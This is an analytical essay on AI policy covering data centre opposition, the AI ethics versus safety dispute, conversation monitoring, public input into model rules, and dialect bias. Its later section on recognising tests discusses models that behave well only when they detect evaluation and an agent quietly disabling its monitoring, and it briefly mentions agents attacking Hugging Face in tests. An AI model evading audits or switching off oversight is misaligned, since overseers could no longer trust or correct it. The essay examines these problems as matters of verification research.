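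Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, has published the most detailed figures on blocked and delayed projects. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that local opposition blocked six projects and delayed ten between May 2024 and March 2025, worth a combined $64 billion. In the following three months, it blocked eight and delayed nine, worth $98 billion.

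These sums overstate the loss to the industry because they include the full value of every delayed project, even if work resumed a few months later. For example, the total includes a $17 billion development near Atlanta because the county imposed a 180-day halt. The researchers also relied on news reports, legal filings and social media, so more press coverage would turn up more cases. Companies were also proposing many more data centres than before. American spending on data centre construction in the first eight months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024.

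A more recent estimate is much lower. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, and that companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that total. The article does not give a source for these figures, and they seem to leave out projects that developers abandoned before a town passed a ban. Many of the bans were probably precautions in places where nobody had yet proposed to build.

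The article also mentions a forecast that investment in data centres will reach $32 trillion by 2050. Together, the projects in Data Center Watch's two reports equal about half a percent of that, though a forecast so far ahead is little more than a guess.

Local opposition has so far probably delayed or moved some computing power without reducing the total by much. After a ban in one Ohio city, a developer can still approach the next county. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are now seeking small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest sites face delays. Companies could also build abroad, though Trump threatened a few days after the election to penalise those that did.

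Local opposition can delay a data centre, and delays matter because the AI industry moves fast. A developer that gets its computers six months late may have to postpone a training run or offer less to its customers. But the developer chooses which work to cut, and it may well protect the training of its most powerful model and cut back on something safer and less profitable. Local opposition is therefore a poor way to steer AI development towards safety, even if it slows the industry down.

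State governments could have a larger effect, particularly in Texas, which has more than 400 data centres. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make Texas the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he said that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic approval system. According to Slade and colleagues, Abbott also paused new connections to the electricity grid during an energy audit.

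Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had described his pause as "in name only" and promised an immediate statewide moratorium. It is unclear how much of the moratorium she can impose without the state legislature. If she succeeds, developers will need to find land, electricity and willing neighbours in other states for a large share of their planned projects, and some of those states have also elected governors who support moratoriums. Total computing power would then be more likely to fall short of the industry's plans, at least for a few years.

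## Whether the fairness, privacy and safety agendas compete

Opponents of data centres could vote for the same ban whether they feared for their water supply or distrusted AI. Researchers who want to restrain AI companies have found it harder to work together. Since 2023, many of them have argued in public about whether warnings of human extinction help or harm the people AI already hurts.

Most accounts describe competition between these agendas as a quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". AI ethics in this sense covers the fairness agenda, much of the privacy agenda, and concerns about working conditions and corporate power.

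### The charge of distraction

Three days after the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, four researchers published a reply. They included the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR (2023) listed harms that the letter had passed over: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The researchers agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data, and a say for gig workers, artists and others whom AI affects most.

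Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, put the moral objection more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that companies use extinction warnings to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, while existing products contribute to wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* reported in May 2026 that Bender still saw such warnings as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power.

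A warning that a product might overpower humanity also advertises the product. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year when their chief executives called for slower development. But the same article reports that after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the industry of recklessness, a colleague wrote in a private group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." That message was not meant for investors, so at least some of the fear is sincere, although sincere fear can still be good for business.

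### The reply from AI safety

The safety side's central argument comes from books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help a machine reach whatever goal it ends up with. A machine much more capable than its makers might therefore resist correction and succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and expect any superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

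If that is right, fixing present harms does not reduce the gravest danger. A developer could pay every artist, equalise its error rates and delete all personal data, and still build a system it cannot control. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that safety researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also complain that their critics answer them more often with insults than with arguments, for example by calling their worries a fetish or a religion.

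In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive". The title of a published reply, *Big bang, low bar*, refers to a principle of risk assessment: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. But nobody can measure that probability, and multiplying an invented one by a very large number can make almost any fear look urgent.

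Most of the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers is about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. Bristow and colleagues identify this likelihood as one of the causes of the dispute, because it determines what people think about urgency, money and even each other's good faith. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

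Hanna and Bender described all-powerful machines going rogue as a fantasy. Small-scale loss of control stopped being hypothetical when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although the attack is little evidence about the odds of extinction. DAIR's point about responsibility has held up well. California is suing OpenAI over how it ran its tests, and nobody is proposing to hold the agents responsible.

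Extinction warnings could be correct and still draw help away from people who need it now. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) split this charge of distraction into four claims. The warnings supposedly increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for the future. The researchers think ChatGPT explains the investment better than the warnings do. They counter the claim about politicians by pointing out that Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do a great deal to reduce present harms but hardly anything to reduce existential ones.

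One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A bigger weakness is that examples of present harms receiving attention cannot show how much attention those harms would have received otherwise.

### Testing the charge on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI. The table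 gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

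The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The only result suggesting that warnings of catastrophe distract from immediate harms is a 0.42-point fall in worry about immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger Study 3 found no such fall, and based on its published figures, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But Study 2 included British participants and had each person rate fewer statements, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

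*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments cannot show that much, because participants read a few headlines once, whereas real coverage lasts for years. Nobody asked participants to divide a budget either, so they could rate every danger highly.

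A survey by Rethink Priorities also suggests that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work. Between February and April 2025, it asked 2,818 American adults to rate statements about AI from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average rating |
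|---|---|
| Bias and privacy violations are a concern ("ethics") | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics matters more than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should accelerate | −0.3 |

Half the respondents saw the plain ethics statement, and half saw the version that set ethics against speculative harms. The plain version got more support, so belittling the other side's concern seems to lose some support. People who agreed with one statement about risk also tended to agree with the others. A habit of agreeing with everything cannot fully explain this, because the same people tended to reject acceleration.

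The survey shows which messages people like, but not which ones would make them act. In the full sample of about 5,600, 56% worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. Their conclusion suggests that safety campaigners, who are accused of distracting the public from nearby harms, may need public concern about those harms more than they threaten it.

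### Money and institutions

Grants to ethics organisations did not collapse after the extinction warnings of 2023. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The organisations might still have received more if the news had not covered extinction.

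Government bodies provide better evidence of safety displacing fairness and privacy. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy from its second edition, and in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. These changes do no harm if other bodies take up the dropped subjects, but nobody guaranteed that. However, the fairness agenda's worst legislative defeat, the repeal of Colorado's duty of care, had little to do with safety campaigners.

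### Who works with whom

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both fields.

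The study's main measure of separation is homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. These percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two fields, so 491 of every 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a single field.

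The calculation works only if every collaboration is either between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher or between researchers in the same field. But Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed" because their work contained keywords from both fields. The calculation therefore seems to leave these authors out or assign each of them to one field. Either choice would make the two fields look more divided than they are, since mixed authors are the most likely to connect them.

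Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, appeared on 58% of these chains. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a better sign of separation between the two fields.

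Co-authorship also leaves out people who use each other's work without writing together, and conference papers leave out most lawyers and campaigners. Experts' worries don't divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert chose three top concerns from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of them picked. The centralisation of power was second, at 23.5%, and was also one of DAIR's complaints against the pause letter.

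### The tools they share

All three agendas rely on similar legal tools, as cases from earlier in their history show.

| Tool | Fairness | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Hiring rates by sex and race | Tests for memorised personal data | Evaluators inside developers |
| Disclosure | Notice that software screens applicants | Access to one's own data | Published safety frameworks |
| Incident reports | Discrimination, under Colorado's repealed Act | Data breaches, normally within 72 hours under the GDPR | Serious incidents, within 15 days in California |
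| Liability | Mobley's case against Workday | Lawsuits under Illinois's face-data law | California's case against OpenAI |

Employees working on fairness and on safety both need protection. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two of the safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 are in a similar dispute. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, so it doesn't help a researcher who finds that her employer's model discriminates.

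Audits for different agendas need different information. Someone checking a hiring tool for bias needs to know applicants' sex and race, while someone checking whether a model deceives its developers may need access to its weights. A law that requires only "an independent audit" could therefore satisfy one agenda and do nothing for the others.

Fairness also conflicts with privacy because checking for bias requires data about sex and race. A company cannot tell whether it rejects black applicants more often than others unless it knows or estimates who is black, and European law restricts the use of such data. The EU AI Act allows an exception for detecting bias in high-risk systems, under strict safeguards.

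### Monitoring conversations

The most serious conflict is between safety and privacy. Suppose a man wants to make a chemical weapon and questions a chatbot about it over six weeks, in separate conversations that each look harmless. To notice the pattern, the developer must store the conversations and link them to one person. If it deletes each conversation after 30 days, it will have lost those from the first twelve days by the time he asks his last question. But the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose for processing the data requires, and nearly all the other people whose conversations the developer stores have done nothing wrong.

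Screening for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector checks 10 million conversations, ten of them dangerous, and catches nine but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is real. Employees must then read thousands of private exchanges, many of them probably about chemistry homework or crime novels. If the detector flags people who write in Arabic more often than others, the company also has a fairness problem.

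Stored conversations can also serve other purposes. In August 2025 Anthropic began keeping consumers' chats for up to five years, instead of 30 days, if the consumers let it train models on them. One reason it gave was better detection of misuse, but the chats also help it build a better product. Outsiders may also obtain stored data. For several months in 2025, an American judge in a copyright case made OpenAI preserve conversations that users had deleted.

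A developer can reduce the conflict between privacy and safety by scanning conversations automatically, keeping only flagged ones for longer, and barring their use for training. This would miss patient users whose questions are never flagged. Regulators would have to decide whether the chance of stopping these users justifies keeping everyone's conversations. An estimate of how many there are would help regulators more than a general appeal to safety or privacy.

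Much safety monitoring does not conflict with privacy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a complete log of their actions need not include any customer's private information. As customers give agents access to their mailboxes and medical records, it will become harder to monitor the agents without also monitoring the customers. Privacy already limits outside evaluators. Anthropic's staff are not allowed to discuss customer data with METR, which protects users but makes it harder for METR to judge how well the company detects misuse.

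### Open model weights

People within each agenda disagree about whether developers should publish their models' weights. A fairness researcher can test an open model thousands of times without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot quietly change the model during the tests. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' details never reach an AI company. Safety researchers can study an open model's inner workings, which they usually cannot do with a rival's closed model.

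The same access to an open model lets a criminal remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor what he asks it. If the model has memorised someone's address, no regulator can recall the copies. Bristow and colleagues list how dangerous open models are among the questions that do not divide people into two camps.

One compromise is to give approved researchers access to the weights on computers the developer controls. This keeps the weights away from most criminals, but it lets the developer choose its own critics, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with their evaluators. The case for full publication is stronger for weaker models, because misuse would do less damage and independent testing is just as valuable.

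### One coalition or several

Researchers who disagree in public have often asked for the same law. In April 2023, two weeks after DAIR's reply to the pause letter, Gebru and Hanna were among more than 50 experts who urged the EU to cover general-purpose models in its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for the same thing, though for different reasons. Roytburg and Miller overstate this common ground when they describe broad support for the 2023 pause across both fields, since DAIR's reply rejected the letter's whole approach.

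California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, gained allies outside the AI safety field in 2024. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, as did the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Opponents included large developers and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that it would harm open models.

The broadest alliance formed in 2025 to oppose a federal provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May as part of a budget bill. Civil-rights groups, privacy organisations, children's advocates and AI safety campaigners all objected, as did many Republican state officials. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The groups did not have to rank their concerns, because the provision threatened state laws that each of them wanted to keep.

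Supporters of the three agendas have therefore acted as separate coalitions that unite against a common threat. Agreeing on a federal law will be harder. Industry wants Congress to override state rules, and safety campaigners might accept that in return for strict federal audits of frontier models. If the override covered state laws on hiring software or face data, fairness and privacy groups would lose those laws in exchange for one that does little for them.

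## What public pressure does for technical alignment

A federal AI law would apply to companies, but many of the complaints behind it are about how AI systems behave. Whether pressure on a company improves its systems depends on whose values a system should follow, whether the developer can make it follow them, and whether anyone can verify that it does.

Suppose a city's housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. Tenants, landlords and councillors may disagree about whether it should help someone write a complaint against a landlord. This dispute is about values, and engineers have no special authority to settle it. Once the council has decided, the developer must get the chatbot to follow that decision in thousands of situations nobody has thought of. Checking the result is also hard, because someone who reads 500 conversations learns only what the chatbot did in those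 500.

Public pressure mostly affects whose values a system follows. It also gives developers a reason to work on controlling their systems, since misbehaviour has worse consequences for them, but it doesn't show engineers how to fix a model. Verification depends even more on technical work. A legislature can require an audit, but auditors will miss any fault that no known test reveals.

### Where ethics and safety overlap

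*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguishes AI ethics, AI safety and existential safety, which means preventing human extinction. Critch and Krueger thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival, but those systems already had ordinary safety problems, such as self-driving cars that might kill someone. A solution to one of these problems might also work on more powerful systems, or it might fail on them and give developers who relied on it a false sense of security.

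Critch and Krueger also argue that fairness, accountability and transparency, which seldom concern anyone's physical safety today, could become matters of survival. If AI becomes far more influential, failures in how people govern it could endanger everyone, just as a badly governed institution can endanger the public now.

On this view, campaigners who demand audits of hiring software may be helping to prevent later disasters without intending to. How much they help depends on whether the audit methods also work on more capable systems. An auditor can rely on a comparison of the rates at which a simple hiring tool selects men and women because the tool scores applicants the same way whether or not anyone is auditing it. More capable systems may behave differently when they are audited.

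### How pressure reaches training

Public pressure can reach a model's training through written rules, human ratings and outside tests.

OpenAI has published its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, since 2024. Some rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping with weapons, while others are defaults that a user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document is written mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a mistake or a deliberate choice. The distinction matters to people who complain, because a company can fix a mistake without changing its policy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision based partly on outside feedback. The public can comment, but OpenAI's staff approve every change.

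Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, for several reasons. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Researchers are still working out how to measure compliance, which is the subject of *SpecEval* (2025).

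Human ratings affect a model's behavior more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Campaigners can influence the ratings indirectly by persuading a company to change its instructions to raters.

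Ordinary users can also influence technical alignment, sometimes with bad results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and later said that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users mocked the new version in public, and their complaints helped lead OpenAI to withdraw it within days.

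Outside tests work by giving a developer a bad result to improve, as *Gender Shades* did. But a developer can train a model to score higher on a well-known test without improving much elsewhere.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many human ratings with a written list of principles. A model judges which of two answers better fits a given principle, and these judgements train the reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

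In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in an earlier trial.

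Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They proposed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, which left 275 statements. They also removed some demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity, so the public could choose only values that the method could teach.

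The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus" (GAC):

GAC = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

For example, a statement supported by 95% of group A and 40% of group B scores 0.38. If group A contained two-thirds of the participants, about 77% of all participants would support the statement, but its score would still be well below the cut-off of about 0.72. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded the statements as instructions.

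The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The paper is unclear about which model was less harmful,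 because it labels the relevant score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

These results show that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model less capable, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle. The experiment had little influence on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

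*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that a publicly written constitution is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, since a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only groups that vote differently from everyone else on many statements. A rule that would harm 5% of people, spread evenly across both groups, can still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

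### OpenAI's survey of model behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI tried a different method, asking people to judge a chatbot's answers and working out from their choices what rules they wanted. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, which made them unrepresentative of many of those countries.

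Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

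The 80% figure probably overstates how much people agreed with the written rules. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so where the Model Spec was vague, the model may have ranked by what people usually like. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed rules using an automated system and a researcher who read participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated system missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals and accepted some. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

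OpenAI was more willing to clarify its rules than to change contested policies. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, describes one accepted change, a clarification that the chatbot may write political material for a general audience about any politician or party. According to the same summary, many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal at the time. Its revised Model Spec of 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) still prohibited tailored political persuasion and restricted erotica, though the company said it was exploring ways to allow erotica for adults.

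The company had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political persuasion. Someone who ranks one persuasive letter is judging that letter, not a campaign that sends a different letter to each of a million voters. But the company also kept the final say. When a company asks the public for its views and then decides for itself which to adopt, it becomes better informed, but the public gains no power over it.

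### Three voters and no winner

A company that wanted to follow the public exactly might be unable to, because a group's preferences can contradict one another even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three people rank the ways a chatbot could answer a question about a disputed political claim.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Present both sides | Give its own judgement |
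| Ben | Present both sides | Give its own judgement | Refuse |
| Carla | Give its own judgement | Refuse | Present both sides |

Each ranking makes sense. Ana wants chatbots to stay out of politics. Ben wants information and hates refusals. Carla wants a straight answer, and would rather get no answer than one that treats a false claim as respectable.

Ana and Carla would vote for refusing over presenting both sides. Ana and Ben would vote for presenting both sides over giving a judgement. But Ben and Carla would vote for giving a judgement over refusing. Whatever the company chooses, two of the three people would prefer something else.

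The order of voting then determines the result. If the group first chooses between refusing and presenting both sides, refusing wins but then loses to giving a judgement. If it first chooses between presenting both sides and giving a judgement, presenting both sides wins but then loses to refusing. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get the outcome they want without changing anyone's vote.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a short list of modest conditions. Two of the conditions are that no single person controls the result and that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

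Reward models hide the problem. A typical reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. If it were trained on equal amounts of data from Ana, Ben and Carla, it would give their three options the same score. A few extra ratings from people like Carla would then break the tie, and nobody looking at the finished chatbot would know how close the decision had been.

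Neither company's experiment solved this problem. Anthropic's participants voted on each statement separately, which avoids cycles but allows conflicting principles to pass, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve any conflicts. OpenAI focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

Cycles may be uncommon in practice, since people often agree. On the median statement in Anthropic's experiment, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. But people agree most easily on general principles, such as that an AI should be respectful, and find out where they disagree when they have to apply them. Better technology cannot settle those disagreements, just as it cannot settle which of the rival measures of fairness COMPAS should meet.

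### Dialect prejudice beneath polite answers

Public pressure tends to correct mainly what outsiders can see, which is a more serious weakness than disagreement. A chatbot that insults black people will cause a scandal, and its developer will quickly train it not to. But people might not notice if the same model judges people more harshly because of how they write.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of hidden prejudice in language models. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they asked the models to describe the writer of each text. In separate tests, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

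One study examined 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The two models trained with human feedback, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, associated only positive words with African Americans when asked directly. But their strongest associations with writers of African American English were all negative, and more negative than any stereotypes that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also assigned these writers less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who wrote in the dialect.

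Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback had widened the gap between what models said about race and their underlying associations. Raters could mark down an offensive sentence, but they could not tell from a single answer that the model would have treated another writer better. The models trained with human feedback were also newer and larger than most of the others, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from this training alone.

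Those models are now old, and more recent tests have found a smaller but similar problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models whose weights anyone can download. It used 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and measured how likely the models were to apply particular adjectives to the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The average result implies that negative adjectives were about 17% more likely when a sentence was in African American English than when the same sentence was in standard English. All ten models showed the bias for roommates, and nine did for neighbours.

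There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The effects were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as saying the person liked red instead of blue. For roommates, African American English made the models more likely to choose "dirty" but also "clean", which a simple stereotype would not produce. The models predicted the dialect less well than standard English, so some of the effect may reflect unfamiliarity. Abdullah and Orji measured word probabilities, and a small difference in those does not necessarily change who gets a flat.

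*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models showed more dialect bias when they rated matched tweets together than when they rated single tweets. Employers and landlords usually choose between applicants, so a test that presents one person at a time may make a model look fairer than it will be in use.

Safeguards can also trigger when a user states an identity but not when the user's writing suggests it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested two newer open models and found more refusals when a user said he was black. When the instruction was in African American English instead, the models hardly ever refused, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

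The ratings may be part of the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined bias against African American English in reward models. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, these models were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in the dialect and often preferred standard English. A developer that responds to a scandal by collecting more ratings could therefore remove the visible prejudice but make hidden prejudice stronger.

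### When a system recognises a test

The dialect studies worked because the models did not change their behaviour when researchers tested them. A more capable system might behave well only when it detects a test. Audits would then miss the problem, and complaints would reveal it only if the harm were visible to someone who could complain.

Suppose that an AI agent breaks its rules in 1% of tasks when nothing suggests a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 95% of tests, an auditor who runs 1,000 of them should expect 0.5 failures and has about a 60% chance of seeing none. The same agent would break its rules about 10,000 times in a million real tasks. Customers would complain about a deleted file, but they wouldn't notice, or complain, if the agent quietly switched off part of its monitoring.

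Public pressure could worsen the problem of models behaving well only when they recognise a test. When a model fails a published test, the developer has a reason to train it until it passes. That training rewards a model that has stopped misbehaving, but it equally rewards one that has become better at recognising tests and behaving well on them. Test questions often have an artificial style, and training can link that style to cautious behaviour as easily as it links any two patterns in text, without the model having anything like a human plan to deceive.

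There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to break rules covertly. Afterwards, the models broke rules covertly much less often, but they also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be under test, and they behaved better when they wrote this. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

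This evidence shows that test results can be too favourable, but not that current models generally behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A model can also detect a test without changing its behaviour.

Researchers have two main ways to narrow the gap. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. If researchers can find the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with a Claude model in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Interpretability may also help with hidden prejudice. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2026 study in which Himelstein and colleagues found biased preferences inside ten models before the models had produced any text. But these methods reveal only some of what a model computes, and suppressing one pattern may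 disturb others.

The other way is to examine real work instead of artificial tests. Evaluators inside a company can read logs of what its agents did on ordinary tasks and compare them with behaviour in tests. This catches misconduct only if the logs record it and someone recognises it. It also requires access, which companies have so far granted on their own terms. Public pressure can help verification most on access, because campaigners who cannot improve an interpretability method can still demand that a developer let independent researchers use it on its most important models.

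### Opposite demands on the same model

The main difficulty so far has been getting a model to do what the public wants, but different groups sometimes want opposite things.

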